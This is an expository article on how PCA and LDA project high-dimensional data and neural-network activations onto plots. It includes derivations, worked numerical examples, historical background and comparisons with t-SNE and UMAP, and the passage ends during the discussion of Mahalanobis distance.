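# PCA and LDA for visualising high-dimensional data and model representations: what each projection preserves

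## What is lost when high-dimensional data is drawn on a flat plot?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) are two standard ways to plot data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions in two. Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, Ronald Fisher published the method behind LDA in 1936, and researchers now apply both to neural networks. Each method picks a few straight axes and keeps only the position of every data point along them. PCA picks the directions in which the data as a whole spreads most, while LDA picks those that best separate labelled groups. The two methods can therefore produce quite different but correct plots of the same data.

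### Points, clouds and shadows

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A row of a medical table with a patient's age, weight and blood pressure is a vector with three entries. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector with 784 entries when its rows are joined end to end. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a dataset is a cloud of these points. Nobody can picture 784 dimensions, but we can calculate the distance between two points the same way as in two dimensions, by squaring the difference in each entry, adding the squares and taking the square root.

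A neural network also represents data as lists of numbers. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list from the one before it. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, and the space containing a layer's activations is its latent space. Li, Li and colleagues note in *LatentGandr* (2026) that the image generator StyleGAN2 has a latent space of 512 dimensions or more. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo collected activations of 4,096 numbers from the language model LLaMa-7B for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

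A linear projection replaces each long list with a short one. Choose a direction $u$, a vector of length one, and give every point $x$ the single coordinate

$$u^\top x = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_dx_d .$$

Projecting a data point onto a direction gives one coordinate, which is a weighted sum of the point's original entries, with the same weights for every point. Two directions give the two coordinates of a flat plot, and the choice of directions determines which differences between points are visible.

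Projecting data onto fewer dimensions can make different points coincide. For example, projecting (5,4), (1,2), (4,5) and (2,1) onto the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives the coordinates 6.36, 2.12, 6.36 and 2.12. (5,4) and (4,5) now have the same coordinate, as do (1,2) and (2,1), so the projection no longer shows that the points in each pair were different.

If a plot's axes are perpendicular unit vectors, distances on it can be shorter than in the original data but never longer. This is because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points is the sum of a part that the plot shows and a part that it drops. Points that lie far apart on the plot are therefore far apart in the data, but points that overlap on the plot may not be close in the data. PCA's axes meet this condition, but LDA's generally do not, so distances on an LDA plot need to be interpreted differently.

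### Measuring spread

The mean of the four points is (3,3), the average of each entry. Subtracting it leaves the deviations (2,1), (−2,−1), (1,2) and (−1,−2). The variance of an entry is its average squared deviation, here (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for both entries. The covariance of two entries is the average product of their deviations, here (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. It is positive because the two entries tend to be high together and low together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with the variances on its diagonal:

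$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix $S$ gives the variance of the data's projection onto any axis. A point's deviation along $u$ is $u^\top(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean, and averaging the squares over all points gives $u^\top S u$. This variance is 4.5 along the rising diagonal and 0.5 along the falling diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, build both one-axis and many-axis projections on this expression.

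Multiplying $S$ by a vector along either of these two diagonals keeps the vector's direction, while most other vectors change direction. For example, (1,1) becomes (4.5, 4.5), which is 4.5 times as long. A direction that a matrix only stretches is an eigenvector, and the stretch factor is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance along that direction. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes PCA as a change of axes to these eigenvectors.

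Suppose each point has a class label, which names the group it belongs to. Points (5,4) and (2,1) are in class A, and (4,5) and (1,2) are in class B. On the rising diagonal, each A point lands exactly on a B point. On the falling diagonal, both A points land at 0.71 and both B points at −0.71, so the classes separate perfectly, even though this axis has only a ninth of the rising diagonal's variance.

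PCA is unsupervised because it chooses its axes without using the class labels, while LDA is supervised because it uses them. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) makes the same distinction. Colouring the points of a PCA plot by class does not make PCA supervised, because the labels don't affect the axes.

### How the spread divides

The comparison between the two methods rests on one identity. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$, $n_c$ for the number of its points and $n$ for the number of all points. The deviation of a point from the overall mean has two stages, from the point to its own class mean and from there to the overall mean:

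$$x_i - \mu = (x_i - \mu_c) + (\mu_c - \mu).$$

Multiply each side by its own transpose, which turns a deviation into a matrix of squares and products, and average over all points. The right-hand side yields four terms. Two of them are cross terms such as $(x_i-\mu_c)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top$. Within one class the factor $(\mu_c-\mu)$ is constant and the deviations $(x_i-\mu_c)$ add up to zero, because $\mu_c$ is their mean, so the cross terms vanish. What remains is

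$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top}_{S_T} = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^\top}_{S_W} + \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{S_B}.$$

The total covariance $S_T$ is the sum of the within-class covariance $S_W$, the scatter of points around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance $S_B$, the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. This identity holds for classes of any shape, and for both pixels and activations. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) uses it on the last layer of image classifiers. Some textbooks define the matrices as averages and others as sums. Ghojogh and colleagues divide by $n$ in their total matrix but not in their within-class one, so anyone using those formulas has to put them on the same scale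 before adding.

One example will serve from here on. Two equally common classes lie in two dimensions, with means (1,1) and (−1,−1). Within each class the horizontal variance is 9, the vertical variance is 0.25, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Each class is thus a long flat ellipse, with a standard deviation (the root of the variance) of 3 across and 0.5 up. The overall mean is (0,0). Both class means contribute the same matrix of products, so

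$$S_W=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_T=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\1&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting a direction $u$ on both sides of the identity splits the variance of any shadow in the same way:

| Axis | Total variance | Within classes | Between classes | Between-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, (1,0) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
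| Vertical, (0,1) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |
| Rising diagonal, (1,1)/√2 | 6.625 | 4.625 | 2 | 30% |
| Falling diagonal, (1,−1)/√2 | 4.625 | 4.625 | 0 | 0% |

The class means are 2 units apart in both the horizontal and vertical projections. In the horizontal projection, the spread within each class hides that gap because the standard deviation is 3. In the vertical projection, the gap is four standard deviations wide. The projection onto the downward-sloping diagonal keeps 41% of the total variance but places both class means at the same point.

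### Why use straight axes at all?

A linear projection is a crude summary of the data, and nonlinear methods can instead bend the data to fit it onto a flat plot. The best known are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). For each point, t-SNE computes an affinity to every other point, which falls with distance along a bell curve. The width of the curve is adjusted for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then moves the points on the plot until their affinities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP similarly lays out a weighted graph of nearest neighbours.

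Nonlinear projections also lose structure. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) join neighbouring points into a graph and ask how many dimensions a plot needs to keep neighbours close and all other pairs apart. For the overwhelming majority of graphs, this number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are eventually too few. A result about most graphs need not hold for most datasets, and points along a path or a ring do fit on a flat plot. Snoeck and colleagues add that linear methods such as random projection also tend to destroy conspicuous structure in two or three dimensions.

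Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE are often better at showing that clusters exist. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE draws sufficiently compact, well-separated clusters as separate clusters. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that clusters in a plot are much weaker evidence of clusters in the data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in a dataset leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each affinity by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 within clusters and 9 between them therefore give the same plot as 1,001 and 1,009, even though the second dataset is hardly clustered. Bergam and colleagues used this to construct a dataset with far weaker clusters than a real dataset of 2,638 cells but a nearly indistinguishable plot. They also made two clusters disappear from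 a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that practitioners commonly interpret the distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve them. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers to document this practice.

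A linear plot is crude, but its axes have meaning because anyone can list the weights and see which pixels or activation entries push a point to the right. McInnes, Healy and Melville, who introduced UMAP, concede in *UMAP* (2018) that the dimensions of their plots have no specific meaning and that the method can find structure in noise. They recommend linear techniques such as PCA where interpretability is critical.

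Fixed weights also allow the same projection to be used as the data changes. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) follows a classifier of handwritten digits that failed to recognise the digit 1 until the 14th pass through its training data, and the digit 7 until the 21st. A linear view of the final layer shows both changes clearly. They are hard to find in t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same passes, because each point's position depends on the whole dataset and all the points move at once.

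Adding a new point to a linear plot takes only a multiplication by the weights already fitted. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* does this with LDA, fitting the axes on cells from donors 1 to 16 and applying them to donors 17 to 31. Curved methods can also add points to an existing plot, but they need a further procedure with approximations of its own. The software library openTSNE can do this, and Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP on 100,000 activations and then placed 500,000 others.

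Researchers read properties from a neural network's activations by training probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear. A linear probe projects an activation $h$ onto a direction $w$ and adds a constant, giving $w^\top h + b$. The final layer of an ordinary classifier has the same form, and the components of a language model also take their input through linear projections. So if a straight line separates two classes on a plot made by linear projection, some linear probe separates the same points in the full latent space, with a weighted sum of the plot's two axes as its $w$. Classes that overlap on the plot may still be linearly separable, because a probe can use a direction that the plot leaves out. Networks also store some information along curves. GPT-2 encodes a token's position in the text along a helix in latent space, and Ning and colleagues chose PCA over UMAP to display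 it because UMAP does not reliably preserve geometric shapes.

A reader may use a linear plot to see where the data varies, which depends only on $S_T$ and requires no labels. A reader may also want to see how the labelled groups differ, which depends on how large $S_B$ is relative to $S_W$ along the chosen axis. In the running example, the horizontal axis holds 10 of the 11.25 units of variance, but the visible difference between the classes is along the vertical axis.

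## What does PCA compute, and what does it preserve?

The data in the running example has a variance of 10 along the horizontal axis. Tilting the axis upwards by about six degrees raises the variance to 10.11, the maximum for any direction. PCA finds this direction, called the first principal component or PC1. It then finds PC2, the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to PC1, and continues in the same way until there is one component for each dimension. A PCA plot normally shows the first two components.

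### Deriving the components

Write $w$ for the unknown direction. The variance along it is $w^\top S_T w$, which grows without limit as $w$ gets longer, so PCA fixes the length of $w$ at one. The usual way to maximise something under such a condition is to subtract the condition, multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivatives to zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left[w^\top S_T w-\lambda(w^\top w-1)\right]=2S_Tw-2\lambda w=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S_Tw=\lambda w .$$

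The solution must therefore be an eigenvector of $S_T$. The variance along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue, so PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

PC2 must also satisfy $w^\top v_1=0$, where $v_1$ is PC1. This condition adds a term $-\varphi v_1$ to the equation, where $\varphi$ is a second multiplier. Jolliffe (2002) shows that $\varphi$ is zero by multiplying the equation by $v_1^\top$. The first term becomes $2v_1^\top S_Tw=2\lambda_1v_1^\top w$, which is zero because $w$ is perpendicular to $v_1$. The second term is zero for the same reason, so $\varphi=0$. PC2 therefore solves the same equation as PC1 and is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue. Later components follow in the same way.

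The calculation also shows that the coordinates on PC1 and PC2 are uncorrelated across the whole dataset, since their covariance is $v_1^\top S_Tv_2=0$. They can still be correlated within a single class.

For the running example, the eigenvalues solve

$$(10-\lambda)(1.25-\lambda)-1=0,$$

which gives 10.113 and 1.137. The first row of $S_Tw=\lambda w$ then reads $10w_1+w_2=10.113w_1$, so $w_2=0.113w_1$. Scaled to length one, PC1 is about (0.994, 0.112), and PC2 is the perpendicular direction (−0.112, 0.994).

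If $w$ solves the equation, so does $-w$, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same PCA plot. If two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors has the same variance, so the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary. Jolliffe warns that nearly equal eigenvalues also need care, because the individual axes may be unstable even when the plane is stable.

### Pearson's line and Hotelling's components

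Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, wanted to fit a line to data in which both variables contain measurement error. Ordinary regression treats one variable as exact and predicts the other from it, so predicting $y$ from $x$ gives a different line from predicting $x$ from $y$. Pearson instead minimised the sum of squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line, which treats both variables alike. In his example of ten points, the two regression lines have slopes of −0.540 and −0.566, and his line has a slope between them, −0.546. He proved that the line of closest fit passes through the mean of the points and runs along the longest axis of the ellipse that describes their spread.

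Pearson's line is PC1, although he minimised perpendicular distances and the derivation above maximises variance. For any line through the mean, Pythagoras' theorem says that a point's squared distance from the mean equals its squared distance along the line plus its squared perpendicular distance from the line. The squared distance from the mean is the same whichever line is chosen, so minimising the total squared perpendicular distance maximises the variance along the line. For Pearson's ten points, PC1 accounts for 99.2% of the variance.

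The name "principal components" came from Harold Hotelling's *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components* (1933). Psychologists already used the word "factors" for a few hidden variables that might determine many observed ones. According to Jolliffe, Hotelling was looking for such variables but called them components because "factor" had other meanings in mathematics. He chose them one at a time, each contributing as much as possible to the total variance. His derivation was close to the modern one, though he used standardised variables and no matrix notation.

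Pearson thought the arithmetic for PCA was manageable by hand, though cumbersome with four or more variables. Jolliffe considers that optimistic, and PCA only came into wide use with electronic computers.

### Computing the components from the data table

Software can find the components without calculating $S_T$, whose size is a problem in high dimensions: for activations of 4,096 numbers it has almost 17 million entries. Put the $n$ points, with the mean subtracted, into the rows of a table $X$, so that $S_T=X^\top X/n$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table as

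$$X=UDV^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are those of $V$. $D$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$. Because $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix, $X^\top X=VD^2V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are therefore the principal components, and the variance along the $k$th is $\sigma_k^2/n$. The coordinates to plot are $XV=UD$. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Component Analysis*, recommend this method as more efficient.

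The four points of the previous section, (5,4), (1,2), (4,5) and (2,1), make a small test. Subtracting their mean and multiplying out gives

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 18 and 2. The singular values are their square roots, 4.24 and 1.41. Dividing the eigenvalues by four recovers the variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along the two diagonals.

The number of points also limits the number of components. After centring, $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so 100 images of 784 pixels have at most 99 components with nonzero variance.

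### What the projection keeps

A PCA plot keeps only each point's coordinates on the first two principal components. We can approximate the original point from these by multiplying each coordinate by its component, adding the results and adding the mean. With only PC1, the four points become (4.5, 4.5), (1.5, 1.5), (4.5, 4.5) and (1.5, 1.5). Each rebuilt point is off by half a unit in both entries, and the squared errors add up to 2, which is the square of the singular value that the projection dropped.

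Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, worked with tables of test scores, with one row per test and one column per person, and asked which table of rank $q$ comes closest to a given table. A table of rank $q$ is one whose rows are all weighted sums of the same $q$ rows. They proved that the closest table is found by keeping the $q$ largest singular values of the original and replacing the rest with zeros. The total squared error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped values, and the solution is unique unless the last value kept equals the first one dropped.

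The theorem applies to perpendicular projections and to any other method that reduces each centred point to $q$ weighted sums and rebuilds the point from weighted sums of those. Any such method produces a table of rank $q$ or less, so it cannot have a smaller squared error than PCA. A nonlinear method can have a smaller error if the data lies along a curve.

Image compression shows how much a few components can retain. Higham (2015), in *The singular value decomposition*, approximates a 1,067 by 1,600 pixel photograph of a blackboard with a matrix of rank 40. Storing the 40 singular values and their vectors takes about a sixteenth as many numbers as storing the pixels.

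For perpendicular axes, a short argument from Jolliffe shows why the leading components win. Take any $q$ perpendicular unit vectors. The variance they capture together is

$$\lambda_1c_1+\lambda_2c_2+\dots+\lambda_dc_d ,$$

where $c_j$ is the squared length of the $j$th principal component's shadow on the chosen axes. A shadow of a unit vector is never longer than one, so each $c_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to $q$. There is thus a budget of $q$ to spend, with at most 1 on any eigenvalue. The best use of it is to spend 1 on each of the $q$ largest, which means choosing the first $q$ principal components or other axes in the same plane.

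An orthogonal projection that captures the most variance also keeps the largest possible share of the total squared distance between points, because the squared distances summed over all pairs equal $n^2$ times the total variance, both in the original data and on the plot.

That total can hide how unevenly the individual distances shrink. The six squared distances between the four points add up to 80, and PC1 keeps 72 of that, or 90%. The two largest shrink from 20 to 18, and the two that start at 18 don't change. But the two smallest fall from 2 to 0, because those pairs of points coincide on PC1. Large distances dominate a sum of squares, so PCA can keep nearly all of the sum while erasing the differences between close neighbours.

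Squaring also makes PCA sensitive to outliers. Adding one point at (8, −2) to the four points rotates PC1 from the rising diagonal to the falling one, which then accounts for 70% of the variance.

### Explained variance

The explained-variance ratio of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. That sum equals the total variance of the original entries, so the ratio is the component's share of the total variance. For a two-dimensional plot, the sum of the first two ratios is the share of the variance that the plot shows, and one minus that sum is the relative squared error of rebuilding the data from the plot. "Explained" here means only that the axes account for the variance, without identifying its cause.

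Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give an example where a plot of the first two components is informative and shows most of the variance. They analysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, thought to come from the early mammal *Kuehneotherium* and perhaps from more than one species. PC1 holds 78.8% of the variance and PC2 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot shows over 95%. All nine weights in PC1 have the same sign, so it measures overall size. PC2 contrasts the lengths of the teeth with their heights and widths. The plot contains a compact cluster, which palaeontologists assign to *Kuehneotherium*, and a broader group that seems to belong to a related animal.

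People often keep enough components to reach 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective. A high ratio is not evidence that a plot separates the classes, because the ratio depends only on $S_T$, and the same $S_T$ can divide into $S_W$ and $S_B$ in many ways. For example, PC1 of the four points holds 90% of the variance. With (5,4) and (2,1) in class A, as before, the classes coincide on PC1. If class A instead contains (5,4) and (4,5), the points, the axis and the 90% stay the same, but PC1 separates the classes perfectly.

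The running example shows the problem with overlapping classes. The separation $d'$ between two classes on an axis is the gap between their projected means divided by the within-class standard deviation. On PC1 the means are 1.106 and −1.106 and the within-class standard deviation is 2.98, so $d'=2.21/2.98=0.74$. If each class has a Gaussian distribution, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer mean misclassifies a fraction $\Phi(-d'/2)$ of the points, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard Gaussian curve to the left of $x$.

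| Axis | Variance | Explained variance | Between-class share | Separation $d'$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 10.11 | 89.9% | 12% | 0.74 | 35.5% |
| PC2 | 1.14 | 10.1% | 68% | 2.94 | 7.1% |

A classifier using only PC1 gets more than a third of the points wrong, while guessing gets half wrong. PC2 has a ninth of PC1's variance, but a classifier using only PC2 makes a fifth as many errors. Rebuilding the data from PC1 alone moves the class means from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to about (1.10, 0.12) and (−1.10, −0.12). This reconstruction has the lowest squared error possible with one axis, but it removes nearly all of the vertical difference between the classes, where they are easiest to tell apart.

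If the data has only two dimensions, plotting both principal components just rotates it and loses nothing. Images and latent spaces have many more dimensions, so a direction with a ninth of PC1's variance might rank tenth or fiftieth and be left out of the plot.

*Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) describes the same problem in photographs of faces. A change in lighting can alter an image more than a change of person does. PCA maximises the total scatter, so it keeps variation in lighting along with variation in identity. A projection that is optimal for reconstructing the photographs can therefore be poor for recognising the people in them.

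Components with little variance can also reveal precise relationships between variables. Jolliffe examined 16 blood measurements from 36 patients. Four of the measurements added up to 1.00 for every patient except one, whose total was 0.99. He recovered that rule from the last component, which had a variance below 0.001, by converting its weights back to the original units.

PCA still reveals groups without labels when they differ strongly enough. In *Autonomous phase discovery*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on a quantum model with five phases. The phases form distinct clusters on the first two principal components of the autoencoder's 15-dimensional latent space.

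PCA can reveal a grouping that nobody was looking for. Zhang, Casasent and colleagues (2024), in *PCA-Plus*, used PCA to check kidney tumour samples for technical differences between processing batches. The DNA methylation data (chemical marks on DNA) split into two groups, which matched the patients' sex rather than the batches. One patient listed as female but plotted among the men was in fact male. The researchers also found that ordinary PCA plots were often hard to read when the differences between batches were moderate compared with the spread within them.

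### Rotation, rescaling and standardising

Rotating all the data leaves a PCA plot unchanged. If $R$ is a rotation and each point $x$ becomes $Rx$, then $S_T$ becomes $RS_TR^\top$. Its eigenvalues stay the same and each component $v$ becomes $Rv$. The new coordinate of a point is $(Rv)^\top Rx=v^\top x$, the same as before.

Changing the unit of one entry can change the principal components. Jolliffe takes a length in centimetres and a weight in grams, each with a variance of 80 and with a covariance of 44. PC1 has equal coefficients for the two and holds 77.5% of the variance. Recording the length in millimetres multiplies its values by 10 and its variance by 100. The coefficients of PC1 become 0.998 for length and 0.055 for weight, and its share of the variance rises to 99.3% only because the unit changed.

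This can also happen with real data. In another set of blood tests, with eight measurements from 72 patients, the platelet measure has a variance over 100 times larger than any other. PC1 is almost exactly the platelet measure and holds 98.6% of the variance, so the PCA shows little beyond which measure has the largest numerical spread.

The common remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every entry then has a variance of one, and the covariance matrix becomes the correlation matrix. For the blood tests, this reduces PC1's share of the variance to 34.9% and spreads its weights over all eight measurements. Greenacre and colleagues treat deciding whether to standardise as the first and most important step of a PCA. They analysed five indicators of well-being in 149 countries. Without standardisation, life expectancy would have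 dominated the result because it was measured in years. With it, PC1 holds 47.0% of the variance and PC2 holds 24.5%.

In the running example, the choice of scale decides whether PC1 is any good at separating the classes:

| Treatment of the data | PC1 | Explained variance | Separation $d'$ on PC1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (0.994, 0.112) | 89.9% | 0.74 | 35.5% |
| Both entries standardised | (0.707, 0.707) | 64.1% | 2.31 | 12.4% |
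| Vertical entry multiplied by 10 | (0.086, 0.996) | 93.2% | 4.03 | 2.2% |

Standardising helps here only by luck, because PCA still ignores the labels. Standardising the data in the last row would make PC1 worse. The percentage of variance explained can't distinguish a good PC1 from a bad one here, since the best and worst in the table both explain about 90%.

Standardising is therefore a decision about which differences should count. It makes sense when the entries have unrelated units, because there is no natural way to compare a variance in years with one in grams. When all the entries share a unit, as the tooth measurements do, the original scale may be meaningful. Pixels also share a unit, and standardising them can do harm. A pixel near the edge that is black in almost every image has a tiny variance, and dividing by its standard deviation gives it as much weight as a pixel in the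 middle, where the strokes are. A pixel that never changes has a standard deviation of zero and cannot be standardised. The entries of an activation have no physical unit, but a few with very large variances can dominate PC1, as the platelets did.

Some programs standardise variables by default and others do not, so two people can run PCA on the same file and get different plots. A caption that gives the explained variance should also give the scaling.

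## What does LDA compute, and what does it preserve?

In the running example, PC2 separates the classes better than PC1, and the LDA axis separates them better than either. LDA chooses the direction in which the class means lie furthest apart relative to the spread within the classes. Here that direction is almost vertical, along (0.028, 1), and a classifier using it gets about 2.1% of the points wrong.

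### Fisher's irises

Fisher (1936) introduced LDA in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, using flower measurements by the botanist Edgar Anderson. The data contains the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width of 50 flowers from each of three species, *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that maximises the difference between two species' means divided by the standard deviation within the species. This ratio is the separation $d'$.

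Fisher's method compared two classes, but he had three species. In *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, Mardia (2023) describes how Fisher used a hypothesis from genetics to handle the third. If versicolor is a hybrid of the other two species, its mean should lie two-thirds of the way from setosa to virginica, and one axis is enough to test this. Fisher's doctoral student C. R. Rao extended discriminant analysis to several classes in 1948. Mardia credits Bryan (1951) with the practical eigenvector solution that software uses today.

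### Deriving the axis

Along a direction $w$, the variance between the classes is $w^\top S_Bw$ and the variance within them is $w^\top S_Ww$. Fisher's criterion is the ratio of the two:

$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_Bw}{w^\top S_Ww}.$$

Doubling the length of $w$ multiplies both parts by four and leaves the ratio alone, so we can fix the denominator at one and maximise the numerator. Ghojogh, Sikaroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Fisher Discriminant Analysis in the Input and Feature Spaces*, do this with a Lagrange multiplier, just as in the derivation of PCA. Setting the derivative to zero gives

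$$2S_Bw-2\lambda S_Ww=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S_Bw=\lambda S_Ww .$$

Unlike the equation for PCA, this is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with a matrix on both sides. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that $\lambda$ equals $J(w)$, so the best axis is the solution with the largest $\lambda$. If $S_W$ has an inverse, the solutions are the eigenvectors of $S_W^{-1}S_B$. If there are fewer points than dimensions, $S_W$ has no inverse and LDA needs a modification.

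Two classes have a simpler solution. Write $m=\mu_1-\mu_2$ for the mean difference. The between-class covariance is then $S_B=\frac{n_1n_2}{n^2}\,mm^\top$, so $S_Bw$ is a multiple of $m$ whatever $w$ is. The equation therefore requires $S_Ww$ to point along $m$ as well, which means

$$w\propto S_W^{-1}m .$$

In the running example, $m=(2,2)$ and the within-class variances are 9 and 0.25, with no correlation. Multiplying by $S_W^{-1}$ therefore divides each entry of $m$ by its variance, giving (0.22, 8). Scaling this to length one gives (0.028, 1.000). The projected means are 2.05 apart and the within-class standard deviation is 0.507, so $d'=4.06$.

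| Axis | Direction | Share of total variance | Between-class share | Separation $d'$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | (0.994, 0.112) | 89.9% | 12% | 0.74 | 35.5% |
| Mean difference | (0.707, 0.707) | 58.9% | 30% | 1.32 | 25.5% |
| PC2 | (−0.112, 0.994) | 10.1% | 68% | 2.94 | 7.1% |
| Discriminant axis | (0.028, 1.000) | 11.7% | 80% | 4.06 | 2.1% |

Projecting onto the line joining the two class means misclassifies a quarter of the points because the projection includes so much of the horizontal spread. PC2 is only eight degrees from the discriminant axis, but its error rate is more than three times as high. A small tilt can greatly increase the error rate when one direction has six times the standard deviation of another.

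Ordinary regression gives the same axis, as Fisher (1938) showed in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*. The regression assigns one number to every point in one class and a different number to every point in the other, then fits a weighted sum of the measurements to these numbers by least squares. The fitted weights $b$ make $S_Tb$ a multiple of $m$. Since $S_T=S_W+S_B$ and $S_Bb$ is a multiple of $m$, $S_Wb$ is also a multiple of $m$, so $b$ points along the discriminant axis. A linear probe trained by plain least squares on two classes therefore projects activations onto the same axis that LDA would plot.

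For setosa and versicolor, Fisher reported a between-class sum of squares 26.3 times as large as the within-class sum. For two equally common classes, this ratio is $J=d'^2/4$, so the species' means are about ten within-class standard deviations apart on his axis.

### More than two classes

With $C$ classes, the generalised eigenvalue problem has at most $C-1$ solutions with $\lambda > 0$. This is because $S_B$ depends only on the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, and these deviations, weighted by class size, sum to zero. Any $C-1$ of them therefore determine the last one, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In any direction perpendicular to all of them, the class means coincide and the criterion is zero. The number of axes also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the data.

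Two classes thus give a single LDA axis, however many dimensions the data has. The projection is usually drawn as a pair of histograms along that axis, and if it is drawn as a two-dimensional scatter plot, the second axis does not come from LDA. Three classes give two axes, so a two-dimensional plot of the three iris species can show the full LDA projection.

In Mardia's plot, setosa is separate from the other two species, and versicolor and virginica overlap a little. The first axis has weights of 0.83 and 1.53 on sepal length and width, and −2.20 and −2.81 on petal length and width. (Mardia prints the last weight without its minus sign, but with a plus sign versicolor and virginica would have almost the same mean.) On this axis, versicolor's mean is 9.4 within-class standard deviations from setosa's and 4.0 from virginica's. Its mean is therefore 70% of the way from setosa's to virginica's,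 close to the two-thirds that the hybrid hypothesis predicts. On the second axis, no two species' means are more than 1.3 standard deviations apart, so nearly all of the separation is on the first.

### PCA on the class means

LDA is easier to picture as PCA with a change of scale before and after:

1. Rescale the space so that the within-class spread is the same in every direction. To do this, divide each point's coordinate along every eigenvector of $S_W$ by the within-class standard deviation in that direction. In symbols, $x$ becomes $S_W^{-1/2}x$.
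2. Run PCA on the class means alone, weighting each mean by the size of its class.
3. Map each resulting axis $v$ back to the original space, as $w=S_W^{-1/2}v$.

To check that this is the same method, note that the class means have covariance $S_W^{-1/2}S_BS_W^{-1/2}$ after the first step, so the second step solves

$$S_W^{-1/2}S_BS_W^{-1/2}v=\lambda v .$$

Substituting $v=S_W^{1/2}w$ and multiplying both sides by $S_W^{1/2}$ gives the earlier equation, $S_Bw=\lambda S_Ww$. Koren and Carmel's *Robust Linear Dimensionality Reduction* also treats PCA and LDA as members of one family of linear projections.

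For the running example, the first step divides the horizontal coordinate by 3 and the vertical one by 0.5. The two long ellipses become circles with a standard deviation of one, and the class means move to (0.33, 2) and (−0.33, −2). PCA on the two class means returns the line through them, and the distance between them is $\sqrt{0.67^2+4^2}=4.06$, which is $d'$. Nearly all of this distance comes from the vertical direction. The horizontal gap is only two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the discriminant axis tilts slightly to the right of vertical.

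The LDA axes are perpendicular in the rescaled space but usually not in the original one, although a plot draws them at right angles. The covariance between the plotted coordinates within each class averages to zero over all classes.

### What the discriminant axes keep

The distance between two points in the rescaled space is their Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(a,b)=\sqrt{(a-b)^\top S_W^{-1}(a-b)} ,$$

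named after P. C. Mahalanobis, who worked on it from 1927. In his 1938 paper Fisher separated the two lines of work: Mahalanobis measured how far apart two populations are, while the discriminant function gives the direction from one to the other.

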